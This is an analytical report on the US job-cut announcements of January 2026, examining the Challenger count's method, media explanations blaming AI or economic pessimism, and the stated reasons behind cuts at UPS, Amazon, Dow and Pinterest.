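# AI or a weak economy: what explains the US layoffs announced in January 2026

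## What did the January 2026 job-cut report count?

On 5 February 2026, the Chicago firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas reported that US-based employers had announced 108,435 job cuts in January, the most for that month since 2009. The firm publishes this count, called the Challenger report, every month. Some news outlets and newsletter writers took the January cuts as a sign that artificial intelligence (AI) was replacing workers, and executives often gave that reason themselves. Others blamed a gloomy economic outlook, excess hiring in earlier years, or the cuts companies make at the start of any year.

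The January 2026 report counted job cuts that employers had announced, meaning positions they said they would eliminate. The firm that publishes the report counts a cut when the plan becomes public, which can be months or even years before anyone leaves.

### The January figures

The total was 118% above the 49,795 cuts of January 2025 and 205% above the 35,553 of December, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026). December is a poor baseline because it had the fewest cuts of any month in 2025. The total was also less than half the 241,749 cuts employers announced in January 2009, in what Bloomberg Law's *US Companies Announce Most Job Cuts for a January Since 2009* (2026) called the depths of the Great Recession.

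The record also applies only to Januaries. Employers had announced 153,074 cuts in October 2025, three months earlier, and even more in February and March 2025, when reductions in the federal workforce raised the count. No later month in 2026 matched January's total. The closest was May, with 97,006 cuts, according to the monthly table in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026). The year's total through November was 692,510, which was 41% lower than in the same period of 2025, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in the November *Challenger Report*.

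The firm also counts hiring plans. It reported 5,306 planned hires for January 2026, the fewest for any January since 2009, when it says it began that count. However, *Challenger Layoffs Approach Recent Low* (Moeller, 2009) lists annual hiring-plan figures from the firm going back to 2006. Insurers accounted for 2,500 of the 5,306. The total was 13% below January 2025 but only 70 jobs below January 2024, so one more modest announcement would have erased the record. It was also 49% below December, but December was a fairly good month, with 10,496 planned hires, the most for a December since 2022 (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, *Challenger Report December 2025*, 2026). Few employers issue a press release when they fill ordinary vacancies, so all of these figures fall far short of actual hiring.

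Four industries made up nearly 70% of January's cuts. Transportation companies announced 31,243, technology companies 22,291, health care providers and makers of health products 17,107, and chemical manufacturers 4,701. The parcel carrier UPS, with 30,000 cuts, and Amazon, with 16,000, accounted for 42% of the month's total. The firm described no single health care announcement of that size, yet the industry's total was its highest since April 2020.

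The increase in announced cuts from January 2025 to January 2026 was concentrated in three industries. Transportation, technology and health care together announced 58,865 more cuts than a year before, while the total rose by 58,640. Cuts in the other 27 industries that the firm tracks barely changed overall, from 38,019 to 37,794, although some of those industries rose and others fell. An explanation of the surge therefore has to account mostly for what happened in three industries.

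### How the firm counts

Challenger, Gray & Christmas is an outplacement firm, which employers hire to help the people they dismiss find new work through counselling and interview coaching. James Challenger started the business in 1962. It tracked layoff announcements for years because it found customers through them. The figures became news in January 1993, when Sears announced 50,000 layoffs and IBM was about to announce the first in its history. James's son John Challenger told the columnist Al Lewis in Fox Business' *Challenger Thrives in Challenging Economy* that reporters called the firm because they wanted data for their stories and there was none.

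The job-cut figure is widely quoted, but the firm publishes little about its method. The January release has no methods section, only a few notes under its tables. The best evidence of how the firm collects its figures comes from a mistake it made in 2017.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas first counted 51,692 job cuts for May 2017, including 20,000 at Ford, in a report reposted as *Job Cuts Jump 41 Percent From April* (2017). Ford objected because it was planning to eliminate only about 1,400 salaried positions. A spokesperson for the firm said the 20,000 figure came from the *Washington Examiner* and *Forbes*, according to Fox Business' *Ford isn't cutting '20,000' jobs, a number cited in Challenger report*. Those outlets had applied a planned 10% reduction to Ford's entire global workforce of about 200,000. The firm issued a correction the same day, and its *2017 May Job Cut Report* (2017)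 lowered the month's total to 33,092, which changed a 41% rise from April into a 9% fall.

So the firm works at least partly from news reports, and a single large entry can determine whether a month's total rises or falls. January 2026 had two very large entries, but the firm attributed both to announcements by the companies themselves, and its August table still put the January total at 108,435.

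The count also includes small cuts. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026) includes 12 nursing positions at Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, which the firm recorded that month after a union press release and a local news story. Its *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025) covers nearly 450 plans tracked that month, an average of roughly 340 jobs each. An economic data page of CME Group, the futures exchange operator, instead gives the source of the count as mass-layoff data from state labor departments. The firm may well use such filings alongside the news, but the Ford evidence shows they cannot be its only source.

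One announcement can cover several kinds of departures over a long period. Challenger, Gray & Christmas noted under the January tables that some of the cuts are workers who will take early retirement or another special offer to leave. Ford's corrected figure of 1,400, for example, came from a voluntary separation programme. Ford was offering 15,000 buyouts (payments to people who agree to leave) to reach that number, according to the firm's *2017 June Job Cut Report* (2017). The firm still called the result a layoff.

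In the summer of 2026, it added a plainer note on timing, explaining that when employers announce a range, or a reduction over several years, the firm "records the announced figure". It does not spread the cuts over the months in which they are due. Procter & Gamble, for instance, said in November 2026 that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Blumenfeld listed that plan under November, the consumer products industry's highest month for announced cuts since at least 2012.

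The firm also assigns each cut a stated reason and a location, which is either the site of the layoff or the company's headquarters, depending on what the announcement mentions. Georgia's total rose from 267 cuts in January 2025 to 31,415 in January 2026, presumably because UPS has its head office there, so the total shouldn't be read as the number of Georgians who lost their jobs.

The firm behind the report likewise takes the reason for a cut from the employer's own words where it can. When the payments company Visa announced a 7% reduction in July 2026 and tied it to an efficiency drive in which AI would reshape work, the report listed the cuts under artificial intelligence. It listed the 12 Montefiore positions under "Technological Update (possibly AI)" because the union blamed AI software and the hospital disputed the description. The firm categorizes these explanations but has no independent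 way of checking them.

The least clear part of the method is how Challenger, Gray & Christmas treats jobs outside the United States. Its releases usually refer to "U.S.-based employers", which specifies where the employer is but not where the job is. The January release gives no rule for foreign jobs, but the firm's handling of Ford suggests that it has counted at least some. Its uncorrected 2017 total included what it called "20,000 global layoffs". When Ford was completing 7,000 cuts among its salaried staff in 2019, the firm wrote in its *May 2019 Job Cut Report* (2019) that it had previously counted "all but the 800 cuts occurring in the U.S." that summer. About 6,200 of the cuts were therefore already in the count, but some could have been American jobs that Ford had cut earlier, so the remark does not prove that the firm counted foreign jobs.

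The January 2026 tables do not show whether the count includes jobs abroad. The four regional subtotals add up to the full total of 108,435, with no row for foreign jobs, so the firm either left those jobs out or assigned them to a US state, probably the one where the employer has its headquarters. Because the total includes a multinational as large as Amazon, it is best read as an upper limit on the number of US jobs in these plans.

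### Plans, layoffs and the number of jobs

Announced job cuts, layoffs and the net change in jobs are easy to confuse. An announced cut is a position an employer says it will eliminate. A layoff happens only when the employer ends someone's job. The net change in jobs is the number of people hired minus the number who left for any reason, so it can be positive even in a month with many layoffs.

Suppose a furniture maker with 1,000 workers announces on 20 January that it will eliminate 100 positions by December. The Challenger count for January rises by 100. Fifteen of those positions turn out to be vacant, so the company eliminates them without dismissing anyone. Another 25 are held by workers who take a buyout and leave in the spring. In June the company dismisses 50 workers. Then orders pick up, and it quietly drops the last ten cuts. Over the same year, 40 other employees quit for unrelated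 reasons, and the company hires 70 people, mostly for a new warehouse. In January alone, it hires five people and loses three.

| The furniture maker | In January | Over the whole year |
|---|---|---|
| Announced cuts | 100 | 100 |
| Layoffs | 0 | 50 |
| Net change in jobs | +2 | −45 |

Each of these numbers is correct, and a headline could use any of them. Real announcements can be misleading in the same ways. Many of the cuts happen through attrition (not replacing people who leave) or early retirement, or "just never occur", as Moeller (2009) put it in *Challenger Layoffs Highest Since 2002*, written for the data company Haver Analytics. Nobody loses a job when an employer withdraws an open position or a hiring plan, but announced cuts can include these too, according to CME Group's commentary on the October 2025 figures.

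The count can also understate job losses, because it may omit employers that let a few people go each month without ever announcing a plan. The 108,435 figure therefore doesn't measure how many Americans lost their jobs in January 2026, and the actual number could be higher.

Job-cut announcements carry some information about the wider labor market. Moeller found that in the ten years to early 2009, growth in payroll jobs tended to weaken when announced cuts rose. The inverse correlation was 67%, which leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. He averaged the announcements over three months, which smooths out the effect of one or two very large plans. A single month in which two companies account for 42% of the total is a much weaker signal.

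Official statistics measure the other two quantities more directly. The Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) is a monthly government survey whose "layoffs and discharges" line estimates how many workers were laid off or fired during the month. Payroll employment is the official count of jobs on employers' payrolls, and its monthly change is hires minus all departures. Initial claims are new applications for unemployment benefits, which the government reports every week. The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires larger employers to give affected workers a WARN notice at least 60 days before a potential mass layoff, according to *Advance Layoff Notices and Aggregate Job Loss*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland.

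The Challenger count is not seasonally adjusted, as CME Group points out, so a month in which companies habitually announce cuts will look high every year. Statisticians usually remove such recurring calendar patterns from the main official series.

In the release, Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, mentioned three possible explanations for the January total. One is AI, although he said it was hard to tell how much it was affecting layoffs and that the market seemed to reward companies for mentioning it. Another is economic pessimism. He reasoned that employers had probably settled most of these plans at the end of 2025, which meant they expected little of 2026. The last is the time of year, since the first quarter generally brings many job cuts, though he thought this total was high for January.

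## How did news outlets and newsletters explain the cuts?

Andy Challenger had offered AI, pessimism and the time of year as explanations, and most coverage in February 2026 built on one of them. CNN instead emphasized that two companies accounted for many of the cuts, and several newsletter writers argued that the cuts had several causes. Nearly all of them used Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Surge in January; Highest January Total Since 2009* (2026), released on 5 February, so their disagreements were mostly about what the same figures meant.

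### The argument for pessimism

Futurism, a technology news site, argued that many executives had been quick to blame AI for the layoffs, but that the real reason might simply be that companies weren't optimistic about the economy. It cited Andy Challenger's remark about employers' low expectations for 2026, which it credited to CNBC, and a report by the market research firm Forrester, which found that many companies announcing AI-related layoffs had no mature AI system ready to do the work. Forrester called this AI washing, meaning that employers blame AI for job cuts they make for other reasons, usually financial ones.

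Futurism named no executive who had blamed AI for a January cut, but the chemical maker Dow and the social media company Pinterest both attributed layoffs partly to AI, according to CBS News' *Layoffs jumped in January as companies pull back on hiring*. Employers cited AI for only 7,624 of the month's cuts, or 7%. Dow's plan to eliminate about 4,500 positions would make up more than half of that total if all of them were counted under AI.

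Many executives had predicted that AI would eliminate jobs later. Andy Challenger said in the release that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had made such a prediction "like many CEOs recently", but that the company's January cut seemed to come more from overhiring and a wish to remove layers of management. Futurism left out both this remark and the 7% figure, although either would have strengthened its case against AI as the explanation.

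It is harder to show that pessimism caused the cuts than to show that AI didn't. A company that blames AI for a cut it made for financial reasons may expect a bad year, but it may also want a higher profit margin or money for data centers. Futurism itself reported that Google's parent company, Alphabet, planned to raise its capital spending on AI from $90 billion in 2025 to as much as $185 billion, which doesn't suggest pessimism, at least at Alphabet.

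The Forrester report can't supply the missing step because it is a forecast of AI's effect on US jobs through 2030, announced on 13 January, about two weeks before UPS announced its 30,000 cuts. Futurism also misread Forrester's warning that companies which automate too many roles may face costly reversals. It took this to mean that some companies' money troubles might come from earlier AI washing. These are different mistakes, because an employer that only pretends to replace workers with AI hasn't automated too many roles.

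Many outlets repeated Andy Challenger's remark. Futurism wrote that he had "told CNBC", as did Small (2026), in *January Layoffs Hit Their Highest Level in 17 Years*, for the magazine Entrepreneur. Newser's *January Layoffs Surge to Highest Level Since 2009* (2026), which also summarized CNBC's article, credited the words to a news release. The release contains them word for word, though he may have repeated them to CNBC. The trade publication HR Dive used the same quotation as a sign of "ongoing pessimism and caution by employers". All of these outlets were quoting one man's inference from the timing of the plans, though a reader who saw the remark in five places could easily have thought that five reporters had found evidence of pessimism.

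CNBC's report seems to have included details that Futurism left out, such as the names of two companies behind many of the cuts. According to the news site Raw Story, CNBC reported that transportation and technology led the cuts largely because of UPS and Amazon. Raw Story also quoted the economist Mohamed El-Erian, who pointed out that the layoffs came while the economy was growing at about 4%. His point means that the cuts weren't simply a response to a recession already under way, but it doesn't refute the pessimism argument, since employers can expect trouble in a growing economy.

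CME Group gave better evidence for a weak economy than Futurism did. In its commentary on the January figures, it noted that employers attributed 73% of the cuts to contract loss, market and economic conditions, or restructuring, and it took this as a sign that business activity was shrinking. The 73% figure overstates the economy's role, because most of the contract-loss cuts came from UPS's break with a single customer, and a growing company can restructure too. But employers still attributed 28,392 cuts, or 26%, to market and economic conditions, nearly four times as many as they attributed to AI.

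Axios' *The jobs market is starting to show hard-to-ignore cracks* (2026) also cited evidence that didn't depend on the Challenger count. Christopher Waller, a Federal Reserve governor, had said the week before that he had heard of planned layoffs for 2026 "in multiple outreach meetings". The article contrasted this with data from the Bank of America Institute, which showed the labor market improving in January.

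The political site Common Dreams cited the January layoff figures to dispute President Trump's claim that the US had the world's hottest economy. One month of layoffs dominated by two companies is weak evidence about the whole economy, either for or against that claim.

### AI in the headlines

The boldest claim for AI was a headline, *AI Killed Software, Now It's Killing Jobs* (Cingari, 2026), which the stock-market site Finviz ran about an hour after the release came out. Cingari connected the job cuts to a fall in software shares, which investors were selling for fear that AI would make complex code cheap to produce. But he gave no example of a company that had cut jobs for that reason, and his text doesn't support the headline. It belongs with the articles that blamed pessimism. He gave AI's share as 7%, called AI a "supporting driver" of the cuts and put more weight on "broader macro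 issues".

The Next Web's *The people we left behind* complained that people were losing their jobs while AI "gets most of the credit". That may be true of headlines, but it is wrong about employers' public explanations for their cuts. AI ranked fifth among the reasons they gave in January, behind contract loss, economic conditions, restructuring and closings.

Some people thought even 7% was too high. Semafor's *US layoffs in January hit highest monthly record since 2009* (2026) reported that David Sacks, the White House's technology adviser, thought the self-reported figure was probably inflated. It also quoted the investor Orlando Bravo, who believed that chief executives were using AI as a "cover" for layoffs meant to raise profits, and that the real AI job losses were still to come. Andrew Stettner of the National Employment Law Project, a nonprofit, told CBS News that companies were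 investing in AI, but that he didn't think they were cutting jobs because they knew it could replace the workers. None of the three estimated how many of the 7,624 cuts had another cause.

Stettner also said the rise in layoffs wasn't a sign of broader economic malaise. He gave the example of construction, which was booming because AI companies needed data centers. CBS News included Andy Challenger's remark about pessimism in the same article and didn't try to reconcile the two views.

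### Two companies and the calendar

In CNN's *The job market was already 'slim pickings'*, Wallace (2026) attributed about 40% of the announced cuts to Amazon and UPS, and explained that UPS was winding down its delivery arrangement with Amazon. That change accounts for a large part of the total without AI or a gloomy outlook, because a carrier that handles far fewer parcels for its biggest customer needs fewer people even in a good year.

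Without the 46,000 cuts at the two companies, January's total would have been 62,435, which is 25% above January 2025 instead of 118%. This somewhat understates the increase, because a fair comparison would also remove the largest plans from January 2025. Even so, the two companies' decisions account for much of the rise. The calculation doesn't explain why Amazon wanted fewer managers or why health care cuts rose almost sixfold.

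Wallace wrote that employers were already hiring little when the cuts were announced. She cited Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, who said that uncertainty over tariffs and immigration policy was holding back hiring plans and that companies were spending money on trying out AI instead. Long's explanation includes both AI and economic worry, but it concerns jobs that employers didn't fill, while most of the January debate was about jobs they planned to eliminate.

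CBS News gave the least alarming explanation. It said layoffs often rise in January because companies adjust their payrolls to meet financial targets for the coming year, but it gave no figures. This seasonal pattern could help explain why announced layoffs were so much higher in January than in December, but it can't by itself explain why they were so much higher than in January 2025.

### What newsletters and blogs added

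*Is AI Really to Blame for All These Layoffs?*, an article in the careers newsletter The Job Hopper, argued that AI was mostly not to blame, citing interviews from other outlets. Peter Cappelli, a professor at the Wharton School, told The New York Times that companies were cutting jobs because they expected AI to take over the work, but that "it hasn't happened yet". Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution suggested that investors would rather hear about AI than hear that a business was struggling.

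The newsletter then listed other possible causes:

- overhiring during the pandemic
- tariffs
- a tax change that affected how companies treated research costs between 2022 and 2024
- higher interest rates
- the federal job cuts made by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which also affected employers outside government

It also offered a herding effect as an explanation. The idea came from the business professor Jeff Shulman, who had told NPR that companies had no reason to stop laying people off because layoffs seemed to be raising their share prices.

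Each of these could cause job losses, but the newsletter didn't check them against January's cuts. Employers cited tariffs for 294 cuts that month and the downstream effects of DOGE for 826, together about 1% of the total. According to the newsletter, Congress had largely repealed the tax change and the Federal Reserve had recently lowered interest rates, so both pressures should have been easing. Of the listed causes, the article had evidence from January only for overhiring, in Andy Challenger's comment on Amazon.

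In *AI Automation and the Labor Market 2025-2026*, the Substack writer Vishal argued that corporate America rarely or never engages in AI washing, which means blaming AI for layoffs that have other causes. Employers had attributed only 4.5% of the cuts announced in 2025 to AI and readily gave other reasons for the rest. He reasoned that companies desperate to use AI as an excuse would probably mention it more.

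This is a useful corrective, but it proves less than he claims. Employers blamed AI for 7,624 of January's cuts in the Challenger count, so at most that many could be AI washing. The small share doesn't show how many of those cuts were falsely blamed on AI, because it would be 7% even if all of them were.

Vishal had a stronger case when he criticized the opposite claim. David Shapiro, another commentator, had estimated that AI destroyed 200,000 to 300,000 US jobs in 2025 and that companies were hiding this for fear of congressional hearings. One of Shapiro's two methods subtracted the average number of announced cuts for 2017 to 2019 from the number in 2025, a difference of about 690,000 in the firm's tables. Shapiro then subtracted the cuts that DOGE, interest rates, tariffs and other known causes could explain, and attributed the remaining 150,000 to 230,000 to AI.

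As Vishal pointed out, a cut without a clear explanation isn't necessarily due to AI, and the economy of 2025 differed from that of 2017 to 2019 in other ways. The result also depends heavily on how much one subtracts at each step. Employers attributed 253,206 cuts to market and economic conditions in 2025, more than Shapiro's whole remainder.

Vishal accepted that the count might miss some of AI's effect. He wrote that Amazon's cuts were a restructuring, but that the company made them partly because it reasoned that a flatter organization could make better use of AI as it improved. The Challenger table lists only one cause for each cut, so it can't show both restructuring and AI.

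*The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, another newsletter article, went further, arguing that employers' belief in AI was producing layoffs whether or not the technology was ready. In these anticipatory layoffs, employers cut jobs because they expect AI to do the work later or want to free money for AI investment. The article cited a survey of 1,006 executives worldwide by Tom Davenport and Laks Srinivasan, in which 39% reported low to moderate headcount reductions in anticipation of AI and 21% reported large ones.

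These shares can't be compared directly with AI's 7% of the January total. The survey counted executives, regardless of how many jobs each had cut, and it wasn't limited to the United States or to one month. The article also reported that two-thirds of chief executives had told The Wall Street Journal they were freezing hiring because of uncertainty about the economy and AI. If executives also consider both when they cut jobs, it will often be hard to attribute layoffs to just one.

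The economist Menzie Chinn was more cautious, noting in a short post on his blog, Econbrowser (2026), that AI accounted for only 7% of January's announced layoffs and 4.5% of those in 2025. Even counting the 20,219 cuts that the firm had listed under "Technological Update (possibly AI)", the 2025 share was 6.2%. DOGE's cuts to the federal government, by comparison, made up 24.4%. Chinn still thought AI was probably at "the very beginning" of affecting the labor market, and he told readers to look for a break in historical trends. He gave no evidence for this forecast in the post.

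A reader commenting on Chinn's post correctly noted that January's total was only slightly above the 2025 monthly average, but that it looked worse without the DOGE cuts. The 2025 average was about 100,500. Excluding the DOGE cuts lowers it to about 76,000, which puts January 43% above it.

Chinn's forecast has held up well so far, at least judging by the reasons employers give. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that employers cited AI for 112,713 cuts from January through July 2026, about 24% of the total. For February through July, the share works out to about 29%. In July it was 33%, and AI was the most common stated reason for the fifth month in a row, according to Revell's *July layoffs drop to lowest level in 2 years, Challenger says* (2026). However, total announced cuts were well below the previous year's.

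The Job Hopper treated companies' stated reasons as proven causes when it wrote that only 7% of January's layoffs "were due to AI". Blumenfeld reported that Andy Challenger was still giving both explanations at the end of the year, attributing November's increase to companies responding to economic conditions and to companies reorganizing around automation and AI.

### Errors in the coverage

The most common mistake was to report planned layoffs as completed ones. Morris (2026) wrote in *Layoffs last month marked the worst January since 2009*, for the business site Quartz, that "Employers laid off 108,435 people last month". According to OPB's *US job openings fall to 6.5 million, fewest since 2020* (2026), companies had "slashed" more than 108,000 jobs. Wallace was more careful and told CNN's readers that the report counts planned layoffs.

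Futurism, Morris, Raw Story and Small also confused plans with actual hiring, describing the 5,306 planned hires as "new hires". US employers hired at a rate of 3.3% of employment in January, according to the accounting firm KPMG's summary of the official survey. With more than 150 million people on US payrolls, that is about five million hires, nearly a thousand times the number in these articles.

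Semafor made the largest errors. It wrote that employers had cut more jobs in January "than in any period since 2009", but the total was only the highest for a *January* since 2009. The firm that compiled the figures had counted more cuts in October 2025, and more than 1.2 million in the second quarter of 2020, at the start of the pandemic.

Semafor also wrote that more than 100,000 workers "were fired at Amazon, UPS, and Dow". Transport Topics' *Companies Announce Most Job Cuts for Any January Since 2009* correctly reported that the three companies had announced about 50,500 cuts between them, almost half of the month's total. Semafor also gave UPS 16,000 cuts, which was Amazon's number; the correct UPS figure was 30,000. Semafor's statement that Amazon was directly or indirectly responsible for more than 40% of the losses is true only with the correct figure. With 16,000 cuts at each company,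 the share would be 30%.

Two outlets misread the list of industries. Wallace wrote that the cuts "were limited to five industries", but those were only the five largest in the release's summary. Employers in 29 of the 30 industries announced cuts, and more than a quarter of the total fell outside the top five. CBS News ranked media fifth, with 510 cuts, when it was 22nd, probably because the release discusses media right after the four largest industries.

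Michigan Public (2026) shows how such errors can change a story. It reported that Michigan "lost 19,714 jobs in January" and set this against President Trump's claim that tariffs were helping the state's car industry. But the state's total may include Dow's cuts elsewhere, because the company is based in Michigan. Carmakers and their suppliers announced only 2,635 cuts nationwide that month, down from 4,549 a year earlier. Even if all of them had been in Michigan, they would have made up just 13% of the state's total.

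Writers also disagreed about whether UPS or Amazon ended their arrangement. *AI Automation and the Labor Market 2025-2026* says Amazon ended it, while Semafor and the Challenger release say UPS did. This affects how to read "contract loss," the largest stated reason for January's cuts. The phrase sounds like something that happened to UPS, but if UPS chose to give up Amazon as a customer, it made a business decision.

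## What reasons did UPS, Amazon, Dow and other employers give?

UPS announced in January 2025, a year before the job cuts, that it had chosen to give up about half of its Amazon business. Its chief executive, Carol Tomé, said at the time that the decision was UPS's and not Amazon's, according to Axios' *UPS stock sinks after announcing cut to Amazon deliveries* (2025). An Amazon spokesperson agreed that UPS had asked for less volume, and NBC New York reported that Amazon said it had offered to send UPS more parcels. "Contract loss" is therefore misleading. The Challenger release's phrase "severing ties" is also wrong, because UPS planned to keep carrying some Amazon parcels.

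### UPS

UPS wanted fewer Amazon parcels because many of them were unprofitable. Amazon was its largest customer and supplied nearly 12% of its revenue, but Tomé said the work lowered the profit margin of its US business. About 60% of the Amazon work lost money, according to FreightWaves' *UPS sees higher profits in 2026 from network, Amazon downsizing*. The main problem was deliveries from Amazon's own warehouses. Returns and parcels from independent sellers on Amazon's site were more profitable. UPS removed about one million Amazon parcels a day from its network in 2025 and planned to remove another million a day in 2026.

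On 27 January 2026, UPS's chief financial officer, Brian Dykes, told analysts that as a result of the second million, he expected the company to eliminate up to 30,000 operational positions during the year, including those of drivers and package handlers. The Challenger count recorded the full 30,000, the largest item of the month. Dykes said UPS would make the cuts through attrition and a second buyout offer to full-time drivers, but he didn't say how many positions he expected from each. The cuts would come "largely" from these two sources, according to Bloomberg's *UPS to Cut Another 30,000 Jobs in Sweeping Cost-Savings Push* (2026), so most would not be layoffs in the strict sense, though some dismissals remained possible.

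The plan also continued job cuts already under way at UPS. The company had ended 2025 with 48,000 fewer operational positions. Of these, 15,000 were seasonal, so the plan for 2026 was slightly smaller than the previous year's permanent reduction of 33,000. Yet Challenger counted only 1,412 cuts in the whole transportation industry in January 2025, the month UPS announced the Amazon decision. Part of the increase from January 2025 to January 2026 therefore reflects when UPS said how many jobs it would cut.

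The lost Amazon parcels don't account for all of the 30,000 job cuts. UPS also planned to close 24 buildings in the first half of 2026, after closing 93 in 2025, and move their work into automated ones. Nando Cesarone, a UPS executive, said the older buildings needed a lot of labor. Tomé said that handling a parcel cost 28% less in an automated building. UPS had 127 automated buildings and was adding 24 more, but it expected the share of US volume passing through them to rise only from 66.5% to 68% over the year.

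Automation would probably have eliminated some jobs even if UPS had kept every Amazon parcel. Dykes said UPS already knew when it signed its 2023 contract with the Teamsters union that it would invest in a network that needed less labor. Tomé told analysts that UPS had not yet planned the Amazon reduction when she set the company's long-term targets in early 2024.

UPS was also handing the last leg of some deliveries in its cheap Groundsaver service back to the US Postal Service. Dykes said the driver buyout might also reflect those lost stops. Where that happened, UPS cut a driver's job because a postal worker took over the route.

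AI had little part in this explanation. Tomé said UPS used AI and other technology in customs work to process nearly 90% of cross-border transactions digitally. That may well have saved clerical labor, but the 30,000 positions were in operations. Neither she nor Dykes described the machinery in the automated buildings as AI. Counting all automation as AI would therefore give AI a larger role at UPS than the company's executives did.

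Andy Challenger's remark about pessimism doesn't fit UPS's plan, the month's largest, very well either. UPS expected its revenue to rise from $88.7 billion to about $89.7 billion in 2026, and Tomé thought the US parcel market, excluding Amazon, would grow slowly. CTV News reported that the forecast surprised investors and that UPS shares rose 4% that day. Some of the company's business was weak. US daily volume had fallen 10.8% in the last quarter of 2025, and Dykes attributed "more than half" of the drop, but not all of it, to Amazon and other low-paying parcels that UPS had chosen to give up. Shipments between businesses were down 5.2%, and changes in trade policy were hurting the international division. Still, the job cuts followed a schedule that UPS had set a year earlier.

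UPS largely carried out its plan. By late April, roughly 7,500 drivers had accepted the buyout, according to the investor site MarketBeat, compared with an estimated 2,000 the year before. If all of them count toward the target of 30,000, buyouts made up a quarter of it. Tomé and Dykes reported in UPS's *Q2 2026 United Parcel Service Inc Earnings Call* (2026) that the company finished the Amazon reduction in June. By then it had closed 45 buildings and had nearly 30,000 fewer operational positions than in the first half of 2025. That decrease includes positions UPS eliminated in the second half of 2025, so it isn't the same measure as the January target.

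On the same call, Tomé gave technology a larger role than she had in January. She said that radio tags on parcels were eliminating hundreds of millions of manual scans a year, and that AI was using their data to plan and route deliveries. This is evidence of technology doing work that people used to do, but the tags rather than AI replaced the scanning, and she didn't say how many jobs either technology had replaced.

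Yamanouchi (2026) reported in *Georgia-based shipping giant UPS raises outlook, boosts quarterly revenue* that UPS's third-quarter revenue rose 6.7% to nearly $22.9 billion while it carried fewer parcels at higher prices. Net income fell 11.3%, which she attributed to the company's supply chain business. In *UPS CFO on the strategic overhaul behind a $22.9 billion quarter*, Dykes told Estrada (2026) that the strategy was "coming to life". Volume in the core business was growing again, and UPS was trying to hire 100,000 seasonal workers for the holidays.

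### Amazon

Amazon's own cuts covered 16,000 corporate jobs worldwide, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Cut 16,000 Corporate Positions to Trim Bureaucracy* (2026), so they had little to do with who delivered its parcels. The Challenger report lists all 16,000, so its count very likely includes some jobs abroad.

In Amazon's (2026) memo to employees on 28 January, senior vice president Beth Galetti wrote that the company was "reducing layers, increasing ownership, and removing bureaucracy", where "layers" means levels of management. She didn't mention AI. The closest she came was to say that the world was changing faster than ever and that teams' speed and capacity to invent had never mattered more. Amazon planned to keep hiring in areas it considered strategic, and it gave most affected US employees 90 days to look for another job inside the company. Some employees in the 16,000 affected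 roles may therefore have transferred instead of leaving.

Amazon had been much more direct about AI before. Besides Andy Jassy's prediction that the technology would eliminate jobs, the company had said it planned to replace corporate workers with generative AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amazon cuts about 16,000 corporate jobs in the latest round of layoffs* (2026). Galetti was cutting the same kind of jobs.

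Galetti didn't mention AI, but she presented the January cuts as the rest of a reorganization that many teams had completed in October 2025, when Amazon cut 14,000 jobs. The company had attributed that earlier round partly to AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon employees face layoffs as company frees up cash for AI spending*. If AI was one reason for the October cuts, it probably played some part in the January ones too.

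Andy Challenger thought overhiring and surplus layers of management mattered more than AI. This is plausible, since Amazon's workforce had grown sharply during the pandemic and the whole memo is about layers. But Challenger was judging from outside the company and offered no breakdown. Neither he nor Amazon gave an example of a task that AI had taken over from the people who were leaving. Amazon could have cut jobs because of what Jassy predicted, but his prediction doesn't show that AI was already doing the work.

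Weak business is the least convincing explanation for Amazon. The layoffs "coincided with booming performance", according to ABC News' *Amazon to reduce workforce by 16,000, company says in email to staff* (2026). The Washington Examiner's headline suggests that Amazon wanted cash for AI spending. In that case, the expense of AI would have led to the layoffs, whether or not AI could do any of the workers' jobs. Galetti's memo neither supports this explanation nor rules it out.

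How the firm classified Amazon's 16,000 planned cuts also affects the month's table of reasons. Only three categories were large enough to include them all, and UPS accounted for nearly all of one of these, contract loss. If the firm gave Amazon a single reason, it must have been either restructuring, with 20,044 cuts, or market and economic conditions, with 28,392. Restructuring is much more likely, because the release says that Amazon "restructures its layers of management". Amazon would then account for four-fifths of the restructuring total.

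### Dow

Dow did cite AI when it announced a program called Transform to Outperform on 29 January (Dow, 2026). The program would eliminate about 4,500 roles, or 13% of Dow's workforce of 34,600. It aimed to add at least $2 billion to operating earnings (before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization), "in part by utilizing AI and automation". Unlike UPS, Dow set aside $600 million to $800 million for severance, roughly $130,000 to $180,000 per role, so it evidently expected to lay people off.

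Dow didn't say how large a part it meant by "in part." It expected about two-thirds of the $2 billion to come from productivity and one-third from growth, but it didn't separate the contributions of AI, older kinds of automation and simpler procedures. Karen Carter, the chief operating officer, told analysts that Dow would also seek savings in raw materials and logistics through the program, according to Manufacturing Dive.

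Nearly everything Dow said about AI concerned the future. Carter spoke of "new ways of working" that the company intended to adopt. Dow expected $500 million of the improvement in 2026, $1.2 billion in 2027 and the last $300 million in 2028. It described no new system that had already proved itself, although companies sometimes announce cuts after one has.

Dow also had other reasons to cut costs. Its sales fell about 7% in 2025, to roughly $40 billion, and it lost $2.4 billion, more than half of it in the fourth quarter. It already had a $1 billion savings plan, under which it had cut about 1,500 jobs, and it was preparing to shut three plants in Europe. In the announcement, chief executive Jim Fitterling referred to a "prolonged trough and structural industry challenges". On the earnings call, he cited geopolitics, economic volatility and advances in AI.

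Dow would very likely have cut jobs in 2026 without AI, though perhaps fewer or different ones. But the Challenger release gives only AI and automation as the reason for the cuts and doesn't mention Dow's losses. Dow's plan could account for more than half of the cuts listed under AI in January, so much of that category may depend on one short phrase in the company's press release.

### Pinterest

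Pinterest also gave AI as its reason, but it didn't say that AI was now doing the work of the people it dismissed. On 27 January the social media company said it would cut less than 15% of its staff, or fewer than 780 people, and give up some office space by the end of September. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Pinterest to Cut ‘Less Than 15%’ of Staff Amid AI Push*, it told regulators that it would move resources to "AI-focused roles and teams that drive AI adoption and execution", which means cutting some jobs to pay for others.

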